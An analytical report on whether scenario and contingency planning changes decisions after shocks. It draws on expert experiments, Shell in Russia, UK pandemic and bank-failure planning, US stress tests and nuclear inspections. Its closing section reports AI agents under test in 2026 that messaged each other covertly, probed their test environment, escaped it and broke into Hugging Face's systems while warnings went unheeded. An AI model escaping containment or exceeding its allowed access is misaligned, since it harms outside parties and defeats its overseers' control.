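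## Whether scenario planning changes decisions and results

The three explanations predict different decisions once managers have finished their scenarios. If managers learned from the shock, their decisions should change. If they were planning to satisfy lenders or regulators, most decisions should stay the same. If they were resisting the lesson, decisions should change only where this doesn't threaten the leaders' favoured strategy.

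These predictions are useful only if scenario planning can change decisions when people take it seriously. Researchers have tested fairly well whether it changes people's judgment, meaning what they recommend when asked. They know less about whether it changes what organisations do, and very little about whether it improves their results.

### Experiments with experts and students

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops at three American transport organisations: a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each had invited shippers, carriers, planners and other people who knew the region's freight to advise on investments for the next thirty years. The organisations meant to use the advice, but the experts would not be held accountable for it.

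A few days beforehand, the experts judged each proposed investment. For the first two workshops, they said whether the agency should make it and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios, randomising within each type of employer. Experts with the same scenario spent the morning working out what it would mean for freight. In the afternoon, the groups compared their results and looked for investments that would be useful in most of the scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

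At the port, 198 of 285 judgments (69%) had changed by the end, but average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. At the state department, 55% of 343 judgments changed, while the number that experts called "highly certain" went from 158 to 157. Supporters often recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence, but these experts were no less confident on average afterwards. Two earlier experiments on students had conflicting results. Schoemaker's MBA students became less confident in 1993, while psychology undergraduates tested by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996 became more confident than a control group.

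The experts' recommendations tended to shift to suit the scenario they had been given. When experts at the port changed their judgment of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were more favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% were less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The experts' own votes decided what counted as useful or wasteful, so some of this effect reflects their consistency with their own views. Still, it suggests that a manager who works through only one scenario may replace one fixed view of the future with another.

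The third workshop, at the federal agency, is the most relevant to the port's choice between a large terminal and a staged one. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside without naming any (the most flexible). Experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%, and the most flexible from 7% to 11%. This is a substantial shift for a one-day workshop, though committing to specific projects was still the most popular choice.

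None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with other experts might have changed people's minds even without scenarios. The questionnaire also described how flexible each strategy was, and the afternoon had been about investments that suit several futures, so some experts may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The statistical test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

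Experiments on students can provide better comparisons. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way. A director might accept a plan that would keep 80% of the port's customers but reject one that would lose 20%. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. The second result is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

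In the experiment closest to the situation of an organisation after a shock, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024, *Overcoming strategic persistence*) had people play a multi-round business simulation in which the original strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the one that won. Imagining these futures helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy.

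Similarly, experts at the port who had been certain of a judgment changed it 37% of the time after the morning session, compared with 71% for all judgments. Part of the gap comes from the scale, since someone already certain that an investment is good cannot become more favourable. But both results suggest that scenarios least influence the people most attached to their current view. This fits the resistance view, although the players in the simulation had no careers or projects to defend. Past success alone seems to be enough to make people hold on to a strategy.

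### When every future starts to seem likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can also make judgment worse. According to Econlib (2006), he asked political experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up and many ways Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

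Suppose the port's managers consider whether the canal will stay open for the next fifteen years, close temporarily, or close permanently in that time. They estimate the chance of each outcome, write a detailed scenario for each, and then estimate the chances again.

| Outcome | Loss to the port | Chance, first estimate | Chance, after writing scenarios | Second estimate rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
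| Stays open | none | 70% | 75% | 48% |
| Closes for a time | $20 million | 20% | 45% | 29% |
| Closes for good | $100 million | 10% | 35% | 23% |
| Total chance | | 100% | 155% | 100% |
| Average loss | | $14 million | $44 million | $28 million |

While writing about a permanent closure, the managers think of a war, a collapsed treaty and a rival railway. Each step seems plausible, so they raise their estimate of the closure's probability. They then raise their estimates for the other outcomes without lowering any they have already raised, and the total exceeds 100%. Rescaling the new estimates brings the total back to 100%, but the average loss is still twice what it was at first. If protection against all these losses cost $20 million, the managers would have rejected it before the exercise and would buy it afterwards, although they had learned nothing new about the canal.

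Tetlock's experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were worst affected when they specialised in the country concerned. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big theory, but on this task the hedgehogs' impatience with far-fetched stories protected them. However, accuracy is hard to judge from two topics. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously would have made their forecasts less accurate.

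The problem remains when scenario planners leave out probabilities, as many do. The port's managers still have to decide how much to spend preparing for a canal closure, and without numbers nobody will notice that the probabilities they have in mind add up to more than 100%. A better defence of the method is that an organisation that ignored warnings probably started with estimates that were too low, so raising them may bring them closer to the truth. That would only be luck, because imagining scenarios also raises estimates that were already high enough.

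People can learn to avoid the error. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training, or no training. The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to consider more possible futures without expecting too much change or giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The forecasters then spent most of a year estimating the chances of real political events.

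The researchers scored the forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). Someone who gave an event a 90% chance would score 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it did not. Scenario training improved accuracy slightly overall, and probability training improved it more. Among forecasters working alone, the average score in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. For teams in the last week of a question, scenario training did not improve the score (0.24, against 0.22 without training), while probability training lowered it to 0.19.

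This is the largest randomised test of anything resembling scenario planning, and its result is more encouraging than Tetlock's. Tetlock was also one of the researchers. But the training combined scenarios with decision trees and several warnings, so it is unclear which part helped. In a four-year follow-up, *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of a later, broader course improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, but they could not tell which elements were responsible either. The tournament's questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, whereas a port choosing a terminal for fifteen years will get very little feedback that quickly.

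### Comparing firms that plan with firms that do not

Better judgment does not necessarily lead to better results. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published two exploratory studies of whether scenario planning affects performance. Phadnis and colleagues report that firms that used it grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital, but they note that stronger firms may simply be more likely to use it.

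Suppose half the firms in an industry are well run and earn 12% a year on their capital, while the others earn 6%, and scenario planning has no effect on either. Well-run firms have curious managers and staff to spare, so 70% of them plan, compared with 30% of the others. Firms that plan will then earn 10.2% on average, and firms that don't will earn 7.8%. A researcher who compared the two groups might credit the gap of 2.4 percentage points to planning.

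Measuring planning first and profits several years later would help, because later profits cannot have caused earlier planning. The firms in this example would still show the same gap, though, since the well-run ones would be well run in both years. Researchers can adjust for size or industry, but curiosity and good management are much harder to measure. Many firms also keep their strategy methods private, so it is difficult to track them over time.

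The comparison is also misleading for firms that start planning after a shock, because they adopt the method when their results are unusually poor. At first they may look worse than firms that never planned. But results often improve after an unusually bad year whatever managers do, so in a study that began in the year of the shock, scenarios could appear to have caused the recovery. Rolls-Royce, which turned to scenarios after its profit warnings, would look like a success in such a study if its profits had merely returned to normal.

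### Shell in Russia

A detailed history of one company can show things that averages hide, such as what managers believed and when they acted. The fullest such history is *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019), which follows Shell's business in Russia from 1994 to 2016 using company documents and 26 interviews.

In 1994 Shell signed an agreement with President Yeltsin's government to develop two fields off the island of Sakhalin, one mainly oil and the other mainly gas. It started with the oil field. When Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, Shell had not yet committed to the gas field, which would need a pipeline the length of the island and a plant to liquefy the gas for export.

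Shell's global scenarios of 2002 included one future in which oil remained the main fuel and another in which gas overtook it and companies that owned pipelines and gas terminals gained the most. In one of its scenarios for Russia the government stayed friendly to foreign investors, and in another it became more nationalist. Early in 2003 Shell's managers asked the Russian government for a letter promising to honour the 1994 agreement. They received the letter and started work on the gas field that May, expecting it to cost $10 billion.

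Much of what followed was not in any of the scenarios. The Russian government took control of the gas company Gazprom and gave it a monopoly on exports. It arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the owner of Russia's second-largest oil company. The cost of Shell's project doubled to $20 billion, and in September 2006 the government suspended the project's environmental licences and threatened to prosecute. Within three months, Shell and its Japanese partners agreed to sell Gazprom just over half of the project for $7.45 billion, which cut Shell's share from 55% to 27.5%. The government restored the licences, and exports began in 2009. Until late 2017, Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia.

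Vecchiato argues that the scenarios helped even though they missed these events. Shell's managers had already worked out that the pipeline and the gas plant would be the most valuable assets and the government the main obstacle, so they quickly saw what each surprise meant. He compares them with managers at ExxonMobil, who ran a neighbouring project and refused to sell their gas to Gazprom on its terms. ExxonMobil still could not export its gas in 2017, although many analysts had thought in 2007 that it had defended its interests better than Shell.

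This is a plausible account of how scenarios could improve decisions, but it does not show that they did so here. The scenarios covered both a friendly government and a hostile one, so one of them was likely to fit whatever happened. Shell's managers could also have learned about the danger from the news. In November 2002 a Shell executive publicly listed several Russian laws and bills that threatened the project. Even without scenarios, a cautious lawyer might have suggested asking for the letter. The letter did not stop the government from suspending the licences three years later.

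The sale to Gazprom is also hard to interpret. A company that faces prosecution and could lose a $20 billion project might well give up half of it, whatever planning methods it uses. ExxonMobil faced a different demand and had different partners, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft, so scenario planning may explain little of the difference between the two companies.

One manager's recollection counts against the method. He told Vecchiato that in the early 1990s Shell's scenarios "increased our confidence" that Russia's opening to foreign business was irreversible, a belief that proved wrong within about a decade. Vecchiato warns that managers who anticipate the wrong future may become more rigid, and suggests investing in stages.

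Whether the outcome was a success also depends on the period studied. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Shell announced that it would leave the Sakhalin project, so a longer study would have to count that loss as well as the earlier profits.

### The Board of Trade, Enterprise and other success stories

The New York Board of Trade's backup trading floor is a more convincing success than Shell's Russian venture because the plan led more directly to the result. According to Rigby's article in Forbes, the backup, planned since 1993, kept the exchange in business after the attacks of September 2001 destroyed the main floor. Without it, traders would have had nowhere to meet and could not have carried on in the same way, however good their managers were.

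However, the exchange had a contingency plan for the loss of a building, and it did not need to imagine several contrasting futures to think of that. Its experience is good evidence that a contingency plan can work when the planned event happens, but little evidence on whether scenario planning helps with a broader question, such as whether an exchange should have a trading floor at all. Rigby also does not mention what the spare floor cost, which readers would need to know to judge whether other tenants should have done the same.

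Enterprise Rent-A-Car coped better with one-way rentals after Hurricane Katrina than after the September 2001 attacks, but this is weaker evidence. The attacks grounded flights across the country without warning, whereas a hurricane hits one region and forecasters can see it coming. Rigby also doesn't compare Enterprise with other rental companies, which might have done better the second time too.

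Phadnis and colleagues give a similar example in a 2016 article for managers. They say a scenario about a deregulated, global market led managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. If this is accurate, the scenario changed a decision, but they call such examples anecdotal. The example also doesn't show whether the investment was a good one.

Even many stories of this kind would not be strong evidence, because successes are more likely to be publicised than failures. Suppose 500 companies hold scenario workshops that have no effect. If each has a 4% chance of coming through a later crisis well, in a way that resembles one of its scenarios, about 20 will have success stories. Consultants will want to tell these stories, and the companies will be happy to be named. The other 480 have no reason to publicise their workshops, and any that failed may no longer exist. Managers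 are also more likely to remember a scenario that came true than those that did not, which adds to the bias.

This is why failures such as the one at Beta Co. are valuable. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that careful study of failures could reveal the conditions under which scenario planning stops working. But published failures are a selected sample too, since few are published and those usually involved academics.

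### A study that could settle the question

There is enough evidence to say that scenarios change people's judgment, at least for a short time. They seem to make people somewhat more willing to choose flexible options or abandon a failing strategy, but they do not reliably reduce overconfidence, and they can inflate people's probability estimates unless someone checks that the total does not exceed 100%. The evidence on decisions inside organisations is limited to a handful of cases, such as UPS and Rolls-Royce, in which scenarios probably affected what managers did. Nobody has shown that scenario planning improves organisations' results. The Board of Trade did benefit from planning, but it was contingency planning rather than scenario planning.

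A better study would start with organisations about to make a similar large decision, such as ports choosing a terminal. The researchers would record each organisation's options and which one its leaders preferred. They would assign half of the organisations at random to scenario planning. The other half would spend the same number of days with the same facilitators reviewing their forecasts, so that any difference would not be due only to taking time to think. After two years, the researchers would check where each organisation had spent its money.

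Such a study is feasible for decisions. Suppose 65% of the organisations that reviewed forecasts chose the least flexible option, compared with 50% of those that used scenarios. These match the shares of the federal agency's experts who chose it before and after their workshop. With about 170 organisations in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A government with many local authorities, or a multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries, could recruit that many.

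Results would be much harder to study. If scenario planning raised the return on capital by one percentage point, and returns varied among firms with a standard deviation of ten points, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 firms in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Planning should matter most in firms that suffer a serious shock, but if such shocks hit 1% of firms a year, only about 80 firms in each group would suffer one within five years.

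The smaller study could also help to separate the three explanations. If scenarios changed decisions except where they threatened the leaders' preferred option, that would support the resistance view. The researchers could test the view that organisations plan to satisfy others by telling a random half of the planning group that their insurer would read the finished scenarios but not see how they were used. If that half produced more polished documents but changed fewer decisions, expecting the insurer to read the scenarios would have encouraged symbolic adoption.

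## Whether planning lasts and fits the next shock

Suppose the port's director writes a good contingency plan for broken lock gates, and ten years later another shock comes. The plan could fail in two ways. It may have lapsed, because nobody renewed the contract for the rail shuttle and the harbour master who knew how to start the plan has retired. Or he may have kept it up to date, but the new shock is a storm that washes away the railway the plan relies on.

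The three explanations for planning after a shock predict different failures. If managers learned from the shock, they can be expected to keep the plan while the danger seems real and drop it after enough quiet years, as the second company in the numerical example did after sixteen. If they planned to satisfy lenders or regulators, the plan should last as long as those lenders or regulators ask for it, though perhaps only on paper. If they were resisting the lesson, the plan should cover little beyond the last event, and they are likely to neglect it once the alarm has passed.

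### How quickly preparation fades

The best figures on how preparation lapses after a shock come from American households that buy flood insurance. Owners decide every year whether to keep a policy, and the price does not depend on whether their home has flooded. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared the number of policies with the dates of floods that the President declared disasters. In communities hit between 1990 and 2007, the number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of the flood than in the year before, and 9% higher the year after. It then fell steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect an effect.

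Even the initial rise in policies is odd, because most of these communities had decades of flood records and public maps of the risk, so owners had little to learn from one more flood. Gallagher found that a model in which owners used fifty years of records could not reproduce the pattern, and that one in which they gave more weight to recent floods fitted it better. Residents may forget earlier floods, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who count only the floods they have lived through. The number of policies did fall back faster in growing towns, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ significantly from the rest. The same rise and fall followed when a second flood hit the same community, so owners had not learned a lasting lesson from the first.

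The effect may last longer where people learn something new from a flood. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied one large flooding episode and found that the rise in insurance disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it. Residents outside the zone may have had more to learn, since the official maps had given them less reason to expect a flood.

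Dropping flood insurance is not always a mistake, since most owners pay premiums 30% to 40% higher than the damage the government expects. Gallagher still thinks that people who discount past floods will probably buy too little insurance, and he suggests multi-year or automatically renewing contracts. The port's director could similarly sign a ten-year contract for the rail shuttle, so that nobody has to defend the cost at every budget meeting.

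Organisations might retain a lesson longer than households do, because they can pay someone to remember it. There are no comparable figures for organisations, since even Bain's published results do not follow the same companies from year to year. The nearest equivalents are the studies of coal mines and drug companies, which found that the effects of an accident or error also faded, but they measured safety rather than planning. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe one case that does concern planning. At the water utility whose managers had not known what to do with their scenarios, someone proposed another exercise ten years later, and there were "few takers".

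### Britain's pandemic plans

The British government's planning for a pandemic lapsed almost month by month. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country was badly prepared and had planned for the wrong disease, although in 2019 many people thought it was among the best prepared in the world.

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and care homes could not take on enough extra patients. They concluded that the country's plans and resources were insufficient for a severe pandemic.

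In March 2017 the government set up a board to act on the exercise by early 2018. The ministerial committee that had asked for the board had held its last meeting that February. In August a senior official warned that the health department was not giving the work enough resources. From November 2018 the board did not meet for a year, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, with the pandemic under way, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

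This work lapsed because other emergencies kept interrupting it, whereas people let flood insurance lapse after several years without a flood. An official told the inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had made the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates the government, rearrange its priorities. Yellowhammer was the most demanding, but Hallett notes that the board would have missed its deadline even without it. Ministers defended Yellowhammer by saying that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff for it and could then use them against Covid-19. Work on one shock can therefore help with another, though in this case the benefit was unplanned.

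Finishing the work on Cygnus would still have left large gaps. The exercise's scenario began seven weeks into a pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus at the start. Officials had not rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown in any British exercise before 2020. The government had come closer in February 2016 with Exercise Alice, which was based on an imagined outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and the organisers listed 12 actions. These included writing a paper on South Korea's experience and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it did not complete the paper or the comparison.

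South Korea had responded to its own MERS outbreak by building a network of laboratories that could rapidly expand testing, and it used them in January 2020. Taiwan had prepared similarly after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Like Britain, both had prepared for a repeat of their last shock, but they were lucky that the next one was also a coronavirus. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, and its most recent pandemic was the flu of 2009, which was so mild that Hallett thinks it gave the government a false sense of security. If the next pandemic had been a severe flu, British planning would have looked better, though the lessons of Cygnus would still have been incomplete.

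The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry Britain could have avoided its first lockdown by learning from other countries. Nobody can test this claim, and Hunt ran the health department when it left the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned.

A plan can fit a shock that nobody anticipated if it builds something useful in many futures. Kennedy, Perrottet and Thomas (2003) report in *Scenario planning after 9/11* that the US Coast Guard developed long-range scenarios about three years before the article and drew ten strategies from them. One was to be able to identify and track every vessel and aircraft approaching the country from the sea. This became highly relevant after the attacks of September 2001. However, at least one of ten strategies was likely to suit whatever happened, and Kennedy and colleagues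 were promoting their own scenario method.

### Crisis exercises before Northern Rock

Britain's financial authorities identified the right danger before the Northern Rock crisis. From 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, rehearsed various crises together. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes what they learned and how long they took to act on it.

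One of the exercises in 2004 simulated a major financial institution running short of cash. The report noted that nobody had thought much about how to deal with an insolvent bank whose failure would endanger others, or who would do it. The economy was doing well, and the Treasury gave other work priority. In 2005 the authorities concluded that the law allowed them only to let such a bank fail or bail it out, and that these options would not be enough in a crisis. After more exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, they decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May they agreed to prepare a consultation document.

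Northern Rock, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, ran into trouble that August, when banks became reluctant to lend to one another. On 14 September it announced that the Bank of England was lending it emergency funds, and over a few days its customers withdrew £4.6 billion. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first run on the retail deposits of a British bank since Victorian times. The authorities published their discussion paper on failing banks in October.

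The delay left the Treasury with poor options. Under ordinary insolvency law, Northern Rock's customers would have waited months for their money, and the Treasury estimated that taxpayers could have lost between £2 billion and £10 billion. The Treasury could not nationalise the bank because no law allowed it to, and none had been drafted. It guaranteed the deposits instead, and Parliament passed a law allowing nationalisation in February 2008.

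Edward Leigh, chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, said that the weakness had been evident in 2004 but "nothing much was done", according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*. This is a little harsh, since the authorities held exercises on the problem for three years, though they treated new legislation as less urgent than other work. A better law might not have prevented the run. The Treasury Committee mainly blames Northern Rock's directors, who relied too heavily on borrowing from other financial institutions.

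The new law was useful when the next shock closely resembled the last. On 27 September 2008 the regulator declared another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, in default. Two days later Abbey National bought its deposits and branches, and the government took over the rest. By 2015, though, the BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* reported MPs' complaints that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the new regulator held too few "war games" and that the national register of risks did not include a financial meltdown. In The Herald's *Key financial lessons not learned*, a Treasury spokeswoman replied that the MPs had missed the point and that the government had learned the lessons of the crisis.

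### Bank stress tests in the United States

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators began testing whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession. In May they told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total. Congress made such tests mandatory in 2010, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still runs them every year.

The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, such as a severe recession in which property prices collapse, and uses its own models to calculate what each bank would lose. The bank cannot choose a milder scenario or make its own optimistic estimate, the way Alyeska's planners did for a large oil spill.

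The test result affects how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is, roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists three parts of the requirement: a minimum of 4.5% for every bank, a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, and a surcharge of at least 1% for the largest international banks. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher.

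Suppose a large bank has $1,000 billion of assets, measured in this way, and $120 billion of capital, so its ratio is 12%. The table shows what would happen under two invented scenarios.

| | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the test | $35 billion | $55 billion |
| Lowest capital ratio in the test | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Fall in the ratio | 3.5 points | 5.5 points |
| A year of dividends ($5 billion) | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
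| Stress capital buffer | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Total requirement (4.5% + buffer + 1%) | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Capital above the requirement | $25 billion | $5 billion |

After the milder test, the bank could pay its shareholders $25 billion before reaching the requirement, but after the harsher one it could pay only $5 billion. If its capital falls below the requirement, the rules limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, and the limits tighten as the shortfall grows. The directors therefore have a reason to take the test seriously even if they think another crisis is unlikely.

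Critics usually say the scenarios are predictable. In 2026 the Federal Reserve tested 32 banks against a severe global recession with trouble in property and corporate debt, similar to the crisis of 2008. The banks lost more than $708 billion, but their overall capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points (Federal Reserve, 2026). This may mean that the banks are safe, or that they have become good at surviving this kind of recession. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 partly because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, whereas the main scenarios of the preceding years had assumed low or falling rates. But the bank had grown too recently to be in the annual test, so a scenario with rising rates would not have exposed the problem.

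The Federal Reserve can change the scenario when it no longer fits. In June 2020 it tested the banks against three possible courses of the pandemic recession, then capped their dividends and stopped share buybacks for the following quarter. The banks came through the pandemic well, but government payments to households and businesses limited the banks' losses, so this does not prove that the tests made them safe.

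One of the banks' own complaints is that the requirement can jump from one year to the next. In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the results over two years (Federal Reserve, 2026). If the bank in the table faced the milder scenario one year and the harsher one the next, its buffer would be 5%. The Federal Reserve also proposed making the test more transparent. This would let outsiders find mistakes in its models, but a bank that knows the models can choose assets that do well in the test without being any safer.

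The Federal Reserve has suspended the effect of new results while it considers these changes. In February 2026 it voted to keep each bank's buffer at its 2025 level until 2027, according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026). The existing buffers, which range from 2.5% to 11.5%, still apply, but the 2026 test could not change them. An annual exercise can thus continue, at least for a while, even when its results have no effect.

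### Inspections in the nuclear industry

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

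Later in 1979, the electricity companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread such lessons. About every two years, INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visit each site to watch the operators at work, look for weaknesses and rate the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

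Plant owners accept inspection by their competitors because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea. Chemical companies were in much the same position after Bhopal, but under Responsible Care they at first assessed themselves. INPO sends inspectors and is backed by a government regulator that can close a plant.

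No American reactor has had as serious an accident since Three Mile Island. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this, because the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and now requires, for instance, that each plant rehearse its emergency plan every two years. INPO also keeps its detailed reports confidential, which may make staff more willing to admit mistakes but prevents outsiders from checking how strict the inspections are.

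Inspectors from the same industry may also overlook the same dangers. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. In 2011 a tsunami cut the power to several reactors at once at Fukushima in Japan. The following year, despite INPO's regular inspections, the US regulator ordered American plants to prepare for natural disasters more severe than their designers had allowed for. Those inspections had grown out of a different kind of accident, caused by a faulty valve and confused operators.

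### Why some arrangements last

The two American arrangements share several features that British planning for pandemics and bank failures lacked.

| | Outside party | Regular date | Consequence of a poor result | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pandemic planning | None with power to insist | None for exercises, and a missed deadline for the work | None | Two departments shared the board, and nobody owned the actions from Alice |
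| UK planning for bank failures | None, since the authorities tested themselves | Repeated exercises, but no firm date for a new law | None | Three authorities shared the work |
| US bank stress tests | Federal Reserve | Every year | Higher capital requirement and possible limits on payouts | Each bank for its capital |
| US nuclear inspections | INPO, with the regulator behind it | About every two years | Lower rating and higher insurance costs | Each plant's management |

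An outside party and a consequence for inaction probably do the most to make planning last. The British authorities repeated their banking exercises voluntarily, but no one faced consequences when the law stayed unchanged. A date and a named owner are also easy to set aside when more urgent work arrives, as the pandemic board found. If an official could have told ministers that they would lose money or powers by pausing the work, the work might have kept some of its staff.

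This pattern rests on only four cases, and other differences between them could explain it. Both lasting arrangements are American and apply to companies, while both British ones belonged to governments. A regulator can limit a bank's dividends, but the Treasury faces no obvious equivalent penalty. Similar arrangements may also have disappeared without anyone writing about them. Outside pressure also does not guarantee a good plan, as Alyeska's plan showed.

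The two American arrangements are also scenario planning only in a loose sense. The annual stress test uses a scenario that someone else has written, and INPO mainly checks how well a plant is run. Managers don't have to imagine a different future for their business under either one, so these cases are better evidence of how to keep up preparations for known dangers than of how to keep a company open to new ones.

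For that, Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend combining scenarios with five other practices: flexible strategies, monitoring of the outside world, an organisation that can change quickly, better decision-making and strong leadership. In one of their examples, 15 experts at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, met every quarter to judge about 20 signs of change each. In another, a chemical producer they call Alchemy worked with managers from 18 business units around 2011 to build four scenarios for its supply chain in Asia. By mid-2014 it had made good progress on the measures that suited most of the scenarios and was suspending those that suited only one. That is about three years, longer than Britain's pandemic board kept going but too short to show that the practice would survive a change of leadership.

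Their advice relies mostly on leaders who want to plan. None of the six practices gives an outsider the power to require planning, so they offer little protection against a new chief executive who loses interest or a director who has a favourite project. The stress tests offer that protection, but they are somewhat less likely to fit the next shock. An outsider who attaches a penalty to a test must be able to defend it as fair, which favours scenarios that are measurable, the same for everyone and similar from year to year. A company's own managers can consider stranger scenarios, but they can also stop planning.

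Hallett's recommendations try to combine the two approaches. She wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design and ask "what if" questions. The governments of the UK would have to publish the findings within three months and, within six months, a plan naming who will act on each one. The reports would go into a shared archive so that the lessons remain available when officials change jobs. But the only penalty for a government that ignored its findings would be public criticism.

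## How AI developers responded to the public incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves and can use tools such as a web browser. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen an agent break the same rules weeks earlier, but this warning was ignored. The breach soon became public, and OpenAI began to change how it trains and tests its models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed breaches of its own and paused some of its work.

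The record of these changes is detailed, but most of it comes from OpenAI, which wants to look responsible, and the State of California, which is suing OpenAI.

### The breach of Hugging Face and the warnings before it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training first left a message for other agents on 12 May, using an internal service meant to supply software. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet.

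| Date | Warning | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a search for weaknesses in the test environment | Staff took this for part of the test and carried on |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the internal service | Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed within days |
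| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of login credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

The claim about 27 June comes from a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarises the complaint, which no court has yet tested. The rest is OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

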